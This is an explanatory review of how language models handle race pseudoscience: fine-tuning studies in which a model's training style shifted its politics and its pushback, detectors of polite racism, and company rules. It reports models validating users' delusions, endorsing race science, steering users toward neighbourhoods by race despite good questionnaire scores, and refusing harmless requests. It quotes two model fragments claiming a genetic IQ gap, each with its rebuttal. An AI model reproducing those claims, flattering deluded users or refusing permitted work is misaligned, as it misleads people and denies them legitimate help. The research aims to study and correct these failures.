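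On other measures, the register with the larger effect varied. In written answers on ten subjects outside economics, graded from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the right-leaning academic version moved 0.20 to the right and the conversational one 0.13. When the models chose between two prepared answers, the conversational version moved further. The original model picked the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the academic version 42% and the conversational version 33%. The conversational version also moved further on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right. It went from −8.38 to +1.38, while the academic version reached only −4.00. The content of the economics evidently mattered, but these results give no consistent reason to attribute the shift to the academic prose.

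A model trained on 100 short, casual answers about music that favoured country over hip-hop had the highest score on the hard-right prompts, 0.65. The answers contained no politics or academic language. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers other questions as that person. Six models from different companies identified the intended political coding of the music answers and test options 92% of the time, so the association is common in what models learn. Some of the associations are very shallow. For example, models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose "starboard" over "port", but not east over west.

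Several checks suggest that the general effect is real:

- Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 147 questions and answers that right-leaning think tanks had published on their websites. The share of very extreme answers to the extreme-views prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7%.
- Three other grading models agreed with GPT-4.1 about the direction of nearly all the shifts outside economics.
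- Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers reduced the right-leaning version's extremity from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the original model's 0.14.

The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3, where training on right-leaning economics answers moved written answers by 0.04. Training on balanced economics answers moved them 0.06 in the same direction, so the political slant of the training answers did not account for the shift in that model.

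### Accurate advice in a pseudoscientific tone

Graham and colleagues used food safety to come closer to isolating style. They trained one model on 100 scientific answers, a second on accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, and a third on outright pseudoscience. They then tested how firmly each model objected when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. Scores ranged from 0, when the model validated the delusion, to 1, when it pushed back fully.

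| Model | Pushback |
| --- | --- |
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Accurate answers, scientific tone | 0.82 |
| Accurate answers, pseudoscientific tone | 0.58 |
| Pseudoscientific answers | 0.10 |

The two accurate versions differ by 0.24, more than the drop from the original model. When a user blamed intrusive thoughts on a 5G mast, the original corrected the mistake, while the model with the wellness tone responded with sympathy and described the wish for decisive action as understandable. The user needed to be told that there is no evidence that 5G masts put thoughts into people's heads.

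The answers differ in more than tone, so the comparison is less clean than it sounds. For example, the scientific answer to a question about what makes bacteria grow in food explains the role of acidity and available water and warns that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator. The wellness answer leaves out *Listeria* and most of the technical detail, and adds a first-person narrator who describes the habits of a careful cook. A model trained on the wellness answers might learn to be warm and personal, and warmth alone could make it less likely to contradict someone.

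Pushback also fell to 0.51 in a model trained on right-leaning answers to practical business questions. Those answers had no wellness tone, so a drop this large doesn't require a pseudoscientific style.

On the hard-right prompts, the model trained to write in a pseudoscientific tone, like that of a wellness magazine, scored 0.13, and the one trained to write in a scientific tone scored 0.15. Graham and colleagues do not dwell on this result, but it is the more relevant one for race pseudoscience. The pseudoscientific tone made the model gentler with deluded users but no more likely to express racist views. The model trained on false food advice scored 0.63, so the effect of false content did carry over from food to race.

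### Style in training and style in a request

Even a clean effect of style in fine-tuning would not show that style in a request has the same effect. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects every later conversation, whereas a request only adds to the text the model is currently processing. Graham and colleagues also kept the users' questions the same and varied the answers, so they changed how the model writes, whereas scholarly framing changes how the user writes.

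In a test that bears more directly on requests, they put five of the training examples into GPT-4.1's instructions instead of fine-tuning it, and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On economics, the right-leaning examples moved its answers 0.21 to the right, nearly as far as fine-tuning did (0.26). On criminal justice, fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right, but the examples moved them 0.11 to the left. Left-leaning examples carried over much better, and on criminal justice they had about as much effect as fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so examples may strengthen a model's existing lean more easily than they reverse it.

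The wellness examples had a modest effect in the same test. On a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous), they raised the scores of the model's answers about health by 0.14, compared with 0.49 after fine-tuning. For science in general, the figures were 0.05 and 0.21. The grader scored tone as well as acceptance of dubious claims, so some of the rise may only reflect the model adopting a wellness tone.

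Graham and colleagues also instructed GPT-4.1 to act as an academic economist who favours markets. It adopted the dry, technical tone, but the views in its answers changed less, and less coherently, than with the five examples. They describe the results as what an academic economist would be expected to write, which fits the genre explanation better than the idea that adopting a style also brings the beliefs associated with it.

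One observation in the paper connects scholarly framing with race. The right-leaning academic model went along with race science when the question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical-music expert behaved similarly, giving right-wing answers on race science and transgender people but left-leaning ones on the environment. An academic style may matter most when the model's training and the user's request both use it. The researchers noticed this pattern while reading the answers and did not ask the same questions in plain language for comparison.

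### An experiment that could separate them

Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one feature of a request and holds the claim constant.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open hostility | Contemptuous or neutral wording, both in plain language | Neutral wording raises acceptance as much as academic wording does |
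| Authority cues | The source of the same finding, either a respected journal or an anonymous blog | The journal raises acceptance even when the wording is plain |
| Genre | The task, either to continue an article or to judge its claim | The model supports the claim in the article and rejects it in the judgement |
| Style tied to belief | The register of an earlier exchange about an unrelated subject, such as soil | After the academic exchange, the model accepts the plainly worded claim more often |

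The experiment would need true claims as controls and a way to test the hostility explanation, because neutral wording might be persuasive for other reasons. Some developers release versions of an open model from before and after the training that teaches it to refuse, and Abdullah and Orji's ten models included both kinds. If reactions to hostility come from refusal training, a model's responses to contemptuous and neutral wording should differ little before that training and a lot after it.

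A stronger test of whether style affects which belief a model expresses would use invented facts. Researchers could fine-tune a model on texts about an imaginary plant that is poisonous in every academic text and edible in every casual one, then ask about the plant in both styles. If the answer changed with the style of the question, that would show that style can bring out a particular belief. Real hereditarian papers can't provide such a clear result because their style always comes with names, data and arguments.

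Researchers would still have to find out which beliefs are associated with academic language in models' training data. Hereditarian papers use that language, but so do geneticists' rebuttals and most of the anthropology of the past seventy years. If a model does take on the beliefs associated with a prompt's style, academic wording could make it more likely to refute hereditarian claims.

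## How can the pattern be recognised in a model's output?

Hereditarian claims and refutations of them both come in academic prose, so a reader has to check the argument, not just the style, to tell which one a model has written. Even where styles differ, the difference is weak evidence. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) tested whether a program could tell fraudulent scientific papers from genuine ones by their wording. A program using five features of obscure writing was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One using many more categories of words was right 71.6% of the time, but it misclassified 32% of the genuine papers as fraudulent. Pseudoscience is also a different problem from fraud, because the people writing it may believe it.

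### Five checks

| Check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Does the cited work exist, and does it support the statement? | No trace of the paper, or a paper that reached a different conclusion |
| Who published it? | A few authors who cite each other, or an outlet such as *Mankind Quarterly* |
| Does the answer use a figure about one group to explain a gap between groups? | A heritability percentage just before a statement about a racial gap |
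| Does the evidence test environmental causes? | No mention of schooling, wealth or discrimination, or a phrase that waves them away |
| Does the conclusion go further than the premises? | A correlation that turns into a cause, or an average that turns into a permanent limit |

Heritability claims are the quickest to check because the reader doesn't have to look anything up. The reader can ask what varies, and among whom, for every percentage in an answer. For example, "IQ is 60% heritable" describes variation within one population, not a gap between two populations.

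Checking a citation takes longer. A search for the title usually shows whether the work exists, but the reader still has to compare its findings with the sentence that cites it. Grokipedia, for example, cited a real study by Noah Rosenberg for a conclusion that he rejects. The publisher is weaker evidence, because ordinary journals also publish hereditarian papers and a fringe journal can print a correct number. It mostly helps a reader decide which citations to check first.

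A reader can test whether the evidence in a model's answer rules out environmental causes by supposing that the environment produced the whole gap in test scores and asking whether it would look any different. A correlation between ancestry and test scores would look the same, so it is not evidence against an environmental explanation. The answer may also mention that a study controlled for parents' education, but that control leaves out income, neighbourhood and discrimination.

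Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, describe a method that suits the last check. They studied false health claims that cite real research. For each one, they wrote down the accurate finding behind the claim, the detail in the study that undermines the claim, and the unstated premise needed to get from the finding to the claim. In one case, a study had found that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection in cell cultures, and the false claim was that a related drug, hydroxychloroquine, cures COVID-19. The false, unstated premise is that whatever works in cell cultures also works in patients.

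The same method exposes the flaw in Jensen's argument from heritability, which is the unstated premise that whatever causes differences within a group also causes differences between groups. Lewontin's example of two plots of corn shows that this premise is false.

A reader who opens a cited study may find the accurate finding behind a claim and still miss the problem with the claim. Two biology master's students searched the cited papers for the passages behind Glockner and colleagues' examples. They found a passage for 88.6% of the accurate findings but for only 72.0% of the details that undermine the claims. Those details came from fact-checkers' articles, so some may never have been in the papers.

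*PseudoBench*, the test of AI research agents, used GPT-5.4 to mark each report for misused scientific terms, borrowed authority or citations, pseudo-data, pseudo-formal models, and how convincing the whole argument seemed. None of its five subject areas is race, but these signs are general enough to apply to race too. Its overall score, for "resistance", is less useful as a model for graders because it penalises good structure and formatting as well as false content. The best system scored 27.4 out of 100, but even a perfectly laid-out report that refuted the claim would lose a third of the marks. Anyone grading answers about race should keep presentation out of the score.

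### An annotated example

Graham and colleagues printed several replies from the copies of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers. One fragment below comes from a reply about Charles Murray's research, and the other from a reply to a question about the model's opinion of Asian people.

| Fragment | Move | Error | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "gap between Black and White IQ scores is due to individual genetic differences" | A precise-looking figure, 70 to 80%, with no source | Treats differences between individuals as the cause of a gap between groups | Any study that separates genes from environment for these two groups |
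| "environmental interventions have limited ability to equalize outcomes across groups" | An appeal to adoption studies without naming one | Treats a gap that has lasted as one that cannot change | The studies' names and results, and a test of what happens when conditions become equal |

In the fragment about IQ, the word "individual" reveals the error. Nobody has shown that differences between individuals add up to a gap between populations. The figure is close to Jensen's estimate of heritability, so the model may have taken a number about variation within a group and applied it to the gap between groups.

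The fragment about interventions follows mentions of transracial adoption and of achievement gaps that persist across generations. Adoption changes a child's home, but not how teachers, employers and strangers treat the child. A gap can also persist because unequal conditions persist. Average scores can rise quickly when conditions improve, as they did in Kenya between 1984 and 1998.

A grader should check whether a reply's verbs report a claim or endorse it, as another example from Graham and colleagues' study shows. When asked only to describe what Rushton's differential-K theory predicts, one model added that researchers' observations had matched the predictions. This falsely supports a theory that applies a contrast between species to human races without good evidence. The reply would have been acceptable scholarship if it had said only what "Rushton predicted" and explained the flaw.

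The researchers selected these replies as extreme examples and shortened them, so the full versions may have contained a source or a caveat. A grader should always assess the whole reply.

### Why toxicity scores miss polite racism

Developers build toxicity tools from comments that people have rated for rudeness or hostility. Neither fragment in the table contains an insult, a threat or a swear word. If someone rewrote the fragment about IQ to attribute the height gap between Lewontin's two plots of corn to genetic differences, the tone would be the same. Readers could not tell from the wording whether the new sentence was true, because that would depend on the soil. A rebuttal full of swearing would score as more toxic than the claim it rebutted. This is why Ge and colleagues could record low toxicity scores for strongly biased replies.

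Research on detecting racism has often focused on overt or abusive language. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) reviewed work in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It found 37 papers that mentioned racism only as a form of abusive language or used "racist" only as a label for offensive speech. In *Machines Do See Color*, Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2024) note that large-scale methods had dealt only with overt racism.

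Researchers who studied racism in tweets about Indigenous people in Ecuador recommend first working out what forms racism takes in a particular time and place, and only then training a program to recognise them, as they did. For race pseudoscience, the equivalent would be a collection of its euphemisms and faulty inferences, labelled by people who understand the science, since a list of slurs would not help much.

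### How accurate are automatic detectors?

*Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021) tested GPT-3's ability to identify racist and sexist passages. The model's average accuracy was between 55% and 67% with no examples or one, and reached at most 85% with several.

Later work has focused on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility through hints, irony or stereotypes. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that models detect explicit hate fairly well but are much worse at detecting the implicit kind. It investigates whether a language model can improve detection by supplying background information about a post.

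*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for classifying comments as hateful or not. The system first decides whether a comment's meaning is plain on the surface, requires knowledge of an event or a group, or depends on missing context, and then handles each kind differently. The table shows how often the system and GPT-4 classified comments correctly.

| Collection of comments | GPT-4 | New system |
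| --- | --- | --- |
| SBIC (English) | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| LHd (English) | 64.5% | 69.6% |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 82.9% | 91.3% |

The new system may do worse on unseen text because, for comments that required background knowledge, Wang and colleagues trained it further on the test comments themselves, though without the correct labels. Its mistakes also show how much tone still affects what it flags. It flagged a comment that praised a video-game player in crude language, but missed a polite one insinuating that a woman owed her promotion to how she dealt with male bosses.

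A detector can miss hateful text or flag harmless text, and overall accuracy combines these two errors. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, measure them separately using sensitivity (the share of hateful texts that a detector catches) and specificity (the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 short texts about each of six groups. With a plain instruction, its average sensitivity was 42.2% and its specificity 97.7%. It caught 75% of the hateful texts about Black people but only 22% of those about Asians.

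In a later test, the moderating model could query other models supplied with Wikipedia articles about the group in question. Sensitivity rose to about 75%, and specificity stayed at 96.9%. The improved system still missed stereotypes that looked like observations, such as a remark that most of the people serving and cleaning at a cinema are Asian. Even if that were true of one cinema, it would not be evidence of what work Asian people are suited to.

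None of these collections tests for race pseudoscience. They mostly contain short comments, whereas a hereditarian argument may have a single faulty step in the middle of a page. Pseudoscience should in one respect be easier to label than hostility, because a misuse of heritability is an error, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a remark is hostile.

The results for scientific falsehoods are also uneven. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) tested models on sorting life-science texts into four groups without labelled examples, which is a hard task. Their F1 scores, which combine how many true cases a model finds with how many of its picks are right, barely exceeded 40%. In *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), a study of misinformation worded with uncertainty, GPT-4o correctly classified 86.2% of the original statements, LLaMA3 64.5% and DeepSeek-v2 52.1%. GPT-4o treated statements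 worded as someone's belief significantly differently from those with any of the other five kinds of hedge. Academic prose is often hedged, so a detector that works on blunt claims may do worse on scholarly ones.

Giving a detector the cited study may not help. Glockner and colleagues found that fact-checking models struggled to use passages from the misrepresented papers to refute false claims, and that the passages could even mislead language models into accepting the claims. When asked to find the passage behind a claim, GPT-4 ranked a correct one first 74% of the time, compared with 36% for a random order. A tool that finds this passage but misses the flaw in the reasoning would make a false claim look better supported.

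The result also depends on which model does the grading. A grader based on a fast version of Grok would probably have passed the ethnonationalist argument that Scarso and colleagues tested, while most other models would have marked it down. Anyone who uses a model as a grader should first try it on passages that experts have already marked.

### Asking the model about its attitudes

A simpler method would be to give each model a questionnaire on racism and distrust the ones that score badly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, eight questions that psychologists developed to measure prejudice against Black Americans. One item is the claim that Black people would be as well off as White people if they tried harder, which ignores discrimination in work and housing.

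The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behaviour. They told each model that a Black or a White person was moving to one of ten American cities, and asked it to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. They rated the neighbourhoods on income, rent, employment and similar measures. On average, all 16 models in this comparison recommended better-off neighbourhoods to White people, though the difference was close to zero for the smallest model.

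Models that looked less racist on the questionnaire tended to steer users more by race. Larger models within a family generally scored better on the questionnaire but behaved worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger safety-trained responses that ordinary requests do not.

Some answers did not reflect a consistent position. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer only 28% of the time. The smallest Gemma 3 model never gave the same answer, although changing the final punctuation mark did not change its answers. It may have been picking the same option number each time.

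Neither the scale nor the housing task concerns claims about genes, but the mismatch is a good reason to grade a model's output in realistic tasks rather than its descriptions of its own views.

### False alarms

A refutation of race pseudoscience shares much of its vocabulary because it has to state the claim it refutes. Giangrande's article on preprints discusses dysgenics, cold winters and admixture regression to criticise them, and a detector that relied on such terms would flag it. The detector would also flag a historian who quotes a eugenics tract. Geneticists also write legitimately about heritability and average differences between populations, for example in neutrophil counts.

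Gajewska and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderation tools relied too heavily on mentions of a group's identity when detecting hate speech. The tools missed implicit hate and flagged legitimate speech, including replies that opposed hatred.

A good test set would pair each pseudoscientific passage with a refutation that quotes it, a historical account of it and a sound genetics text in similar language. Evaluators should report results for each kind of text separately, because overall specificity can hide a failure on one kind. If refutations made up 1% of the harmless texts, a detector that flagged every refutation and no other harmless text would still have a specificity of 99%.

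Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when true cases are rare. Suppose that 1 text in 1,000 is race pseudoscience, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are pseudoscience, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged texts are true cases, or 1.8%. In general:

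share of flagged texts that are true cases = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Here p is the share of all texts that are pseudoscience. The table applies the formula to the same 100,000 texts, using the error rates of real detectors of implicit hate or fraud. The results are therefore only a rough guide to what a detector of race pseudoscience might achieve.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share that are true |
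| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The illustration above | 90% | 95% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Plain instruction, Gajewska and colleagues | 42.2% | 97.7% | 42 | 2,298 | 1.8% |
| Consulting system, Gajewska and colleagues | 75% | 96.9% | 75 | 3,097 | 2.4% |
| Word categories, *Retractions Revisited* | 75.1% | 68.0% | 75 | 31,968 | 0.2% |

A detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of the texts it flags to be true cases. Narrowing the range of texts it checks is easier. If it checked only answers to questions about race and intelligence, and 1 in 10 of those answers were pseudoscience, two thirds of the flagged texts would be true cases with the original error rates.

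Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged texts would raise the share that are actually pseudoscience from 1.8% to about 24% if the two detectors' errors were independent. They probably would not be, because both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same refutations. People would still have to read the texts that both flagged.

### What a layperson can check

A layperson can recognise much of the pattern without training in genetics. They can search for a cited paper, look up its publisher, and notice when an answer moves from heritability to a racial gap. They can also check whether the answer mentions environmental causes, and whether it reports a claim or asserts it as true.

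The pattern is hard to recognise mainly because the answer will sound expert. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that most people have never before met a machine fluent enough to pass for a human expert. They expect models to give mainstream answers to technical questions most of the time, because mainstream science dominates online content. That may be less true of narrow topics such as national IQ, where Lynn's figures have circulated for more than twenty years.

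Other checks need an expert. A layperson can see that a study used controls, but a social scientist is better placed to judge whether those controls capture the conditions that matter. It takes a geneticist to judge whether two groups' polygenic scores are comparable, and someone who knows survey methods to judge whether a country's test sample represents its population. If a reader without the relevant training finds no error in a technical argument, the argument is still unchecked.

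## How should a model answer such a request?

A student who cannot check a technical argument depends on the model to point out its errors. Suppose a first-year psychology student writing an essay asks how far the heritability of IQ explains the gap in average test scores between Black and White Americans. The question is innocent, but it can lead to Jensen's mistake of using heritability within groups to explain a gap between them. A model could refuse, survey "both sides", or state the claim together with its flaws. If the student asked for a persuasive essay instead, the model could also argue the hereditarian case.

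### One question, four answers

A model might refuse in one sentence to discuss race and intelligence. That refusal would contain no false claims and nothing that could be pasted into an essay as evidence. But the student still has to write the essay, so they will look elsewhere and may find Lynn's national IQ figures or one of the preprints that Giangrande counted. They also won't learn why heritability can't be used to answer the question, which the model could explain with a simple example of two plots of corn.

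A survey of both sides can mislead even if each statement in it is true. It might report that hereditarian researchers attribute part of the gap to genes, that others emphasise schooling and discrimination, and that the debate continues. Together these statements suggest that the evidence is roughly balanced, but hereditarian researchers have no method that separates genes from environment for these two groups. The survey also fails to answer the question about heritability, which does have an answer.

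An answer that states the claim and its flaws could be this short:

> Heritability describes how much of the variation within one population goes with genetic variation, under that population's conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap between two groups. A trait can be highly heritable within both groups even if the whole difference between them comes from their environments. Arthur Jensen argued in 1969 that high heritability made a partly genetic gap likely, and Richard Lewontin's 1970 reply explains the error. Black and White Americans differ on average in wealth, schooling and exposure to discrimination, and no study has separated the effects of those differences from genetic effects.

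The student gets a direct answer, a reason and a source to look up. The answer also avoids the opposite false claim, that geneticists have measured the genetic contribution and found it to be zero. Its main weakness is that the model must be able to identify the flaw. If the model invents a rebuttal or cites a paper that does not exist, hereditarian writers can easily discredit the answer.

Advocacy is harder to judge because students practise arguing positions they reject. A model can write a persuasive essay in favour of higher taxes without saying anything false, since people disagree about taxes partly because they want different things. A persuasive essay for the hereditarian claim depends on an unsupported step from individuals to groups, and it works best if the reader doesn't notice that step. The essay can also circulate without the request that explains why it was written. For a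 debating class, the model could still show how the argument works by presenting it as Jensen's and following it with Lewontin's reply.

### Is it safer to refuse?

The case for refusing is that any serious answer may lend the claim credibility. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this reason when it declined to score Salter's argument, and Hicks's point about implicature supports it. This is a strong objection to a bare score or a persuasive essay, but a weaker one to an explanation of the error. Hereditarian papers are easy to find, so refusing does not keep the claim from anyone, but it may keep people who have just encountered the claim from seeing the rebuttal.

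Refusals also affect people who have good reasons to ask. A historian may want a summary of an early issue of *Mankind Quarterly*, a teacher may be preparing a lesson on Jensen, and a geneticist may need help comparing polygenic scores across populations. They all use the same words as someone seeking support for a racial hierarchy. A refusal may also seem to confirm Garrett's old claim that scientists are hiding the truth, though nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with chatbots.

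Researchers have measured excessive refusal in general. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is now very old, but Kanke's experiment showed that newer ones still refuse for reasons that have little to do with whether a claim is true. *RefusalBench* found huge differences between models. None of these tests used questions about race and intelligence, so the rate of excessive refusal on this subject is unknown.

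There is better evidence that correction by a chatbot can change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The model answered each person's arguments with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and remained lower two months later. A control group that talked to the model about an unrelated subject showed no comparable change.

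In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, which is a strong reason for a model not to write one-sided advocacy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the theories, but the same instruction might help less with race pseudoscience, where every stated fact can be accurate and only the inference wrong.

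Neither experiment concerned hereditarian claims. The closest evidence comes from *Toward a more humane genetics education* (2019), in which Donovan, Semmens and colleagues ran randomised trials with school students and adults. Learning how little human genetic variation lies between races weakened participants' belief that races differ innately. A chatbot could teach the same material, but it is unclear whether one good paragraph would have any lasting effect, because these participants had proper lessons and the people in the conspiracy study had a whole conversation.

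### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it ranks rules by who can change them. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that nobody can override a "Root" rule during a conversation, but a user can switch off a "User" rule by asking explicitly. An implicit cue in the context is enough to override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

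In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and kept objectivity as a strong default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may explicitly request a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. A student who writes "cognitive ability differentials" has therefore not asked for a hereditarian answer.

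Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The worked examples in earlier versions are therefore still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI intends, though it may have revised some of them.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model that accepted a hereditarian claim in academic wording but rejected it in plain wording would break this rule. A model can still respond to real evidence, since evidence changes more than the phrasing.

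On factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support, and it warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. On contested topics, it wants them to describe the significant views in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. A model following either rule should explain Jensen's error. But OpenAI also wants its models to generally avoid taking a stance on moral questions, and a model could mistake the student's question for a moral one because the subject is politically sensitive.

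Two of OpenAI's examples come close to the student's case. In one, a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity. OpenAI wants the model to supply the figures with a source and a note that the differences reflect a complex mix of factors, including socioeconomic status and the quality of schooling, and it counts a refusal as a violation. The note is useful but vague enough that a reader who already believes the hereditarian claim can count genes among the unnamed factors. In the other, the model writes a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, which OpenAI treats as legitimate criticism of a pseudoscientific practice.

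A student might instead paste in a hereditarian article and ask for a summary. OpenAI lets models summarise or translate text that a user supplies, even if they would not be allowed to write it themselves, because the user already has it. On its own, this rule would lead a model to repeat the article's claims without criticism. But OpenAI also considers withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding to be lying by omission. A model could follow both rules by summarising the article faithfully and then adding two sentences on its main flaw. The note should be short, because the October 2026 version also tells models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to 日本時事新聞.

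The rules on persuasive writing and hateful content are hard to reconcile for the debating essay. OpenAI generally wants models to argue any position on request. For example, a model should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. But it must not write a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS, even with a disclaimer.

Root-level rules also forbid content that demeans people because of their race. A model may quote such content for education or analysis without endorsing or legitimising it. For instance, it may quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it identifies the line as propaganda and explains the harm, but giving the line with only a date is a violation.

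A polite essay arguing that Black people are innately less intelligent contains no insult and rests on an inference that the evidence does not support. A model may write it for any user who asks if it counts as an opinion, but for nobody if it counts as demeaning content. The second reading seems to fit the ban on legitimising hateful content better, since the essay's purpose is to make a racial hierarchy look scientific. The published examples do not settle this difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases.

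OpenAI says elsewhere that it does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions very broadly. That is a good reason to let models argue unpopular opinions about taxes or immigration, but it applies less here, because someone can reject Jensen's inference on statistical grounds alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck. A worked example on hereditarian essays would be a sensible request.

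### Anthropic's constitution and Grok's instructions

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains why. The Decoder reports that rigid rules remain only for a few absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints". These cover dangers such as biological weapons, and none concerns racist writing, so Claude has to weigh such requests case by case, considering both access to information and the fair treatment of people.

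Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions when informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not like it. For the student's question about heritability, this leads to the same answer as OpenAI's rules. It is less clear how Claude should answer if asked whether genes contribute anything to the gap. The accurate reply is that nobody can currently measure the contribution, but a model could mistake this for ambiguous evidence and only survey both sides.

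Anthropic's honesty rules allow Claude to write the debating essay. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the rules apply to sincere assertions and exempt "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate. The decision therefore depends on how Claude weighs the possible harm against the educational use. Two versions of Claude could reasonably decide differently, so a user cannot predict the outcome from the constitution.

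xAI's published instructions for Grok are of another kind. They are system prompts, which tell the model how to handle conversations, and they contain little explanation of why. In July 2025 they told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on subjective claims and statistics, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. xAI deleted that last instruction the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies on X.

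Requiring claims to be well substantiated would exclude race pseudoscience if the model could recognise it, but the fast versions of Grok that rated Salter's argument highly a few months later evidently could not. Seeking sources from all parties is reasonable for a political dispute, but when a claim is a scientific error, it encourages the model to survey both sides. Published prompts are also a poor guide to Grok's overall rules, because they may be incomplete and do not show what xAI rewards during training.

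OpenAI's document is the easiest of the three to check a model against, because it gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Anthropic's helps more with unanticipated cases, if the model's judgement is good. But written rules don't show how a model behaves. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic promises to report any differences openly in the system cards that accompany new models.

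### Which safeguards have been tested?

Researchers have tried only one of the main safeguards, outside audits, on race pseudoscience itself. Ge and colleagues tested two defences, but these were aimed at stereotypes and helped only one of three models.

Automatic citation checks should be good at catching invented studies, because a program can look up whether a paper exists, but they would be much less useful against real papers with bad data. Journals have retracted very few papers that use Lynn's national IQ figures, so a search for retraction notices would miss nearly all of them. Checking whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it would help with misused research such as Rosenberg's, but models struggled with this in Glockner and colleagues' tests.

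Better source selection in search would deal with the problem earlier. A search company could keep a public list of datasets that specialists have discredited, and withhold any summary that relies on one without mentioning its faults. This would have stopped AI Overviews from presenting Lynn's numbers as plain facts, while still letting a student ask what is wrong with them. Favouring prestigious sources would not be enough, because Lynn's figures appear in ordinary journals and prestige made Zhu and colleagues' fake papers more persuasive. The list is only a proposal, and it would need a fair way to add and remove entries. Otherwise the company could suppress sound research, which Woodley and colleagues fear stricter journal rules would do.

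Both OpenAI and Anthropic now hope to improve models' behaviour by teaching them reasons. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's argument that models need to apply broad principles to handle new situations well. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. This approach could help with race pseudoscience, because a model trained to react to the words "race" and "IQ" will refuse a historian's request and miss a euphemism such as "human biodiversity". A model that has learned the flaw in Jensen's argument can also recognise it in arguments about income or crime.

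Nobody has published a test of this on race pseudoscience. One could train a model on explanations of the error that use only test scores as examples, then check whether it catches the same error in claims about other traits. Meguimtsop and Acuna's results are a reason for caution, because their models carried out most of the disguised requests that they had correctly identified as misconduct. Training may also need to reward the model for applying its understanding of the flaw when it writes an essay or a summary. OpenAI is exploring new training methods for its core values and, according to Newsroom America, plans to share the results in future updates.

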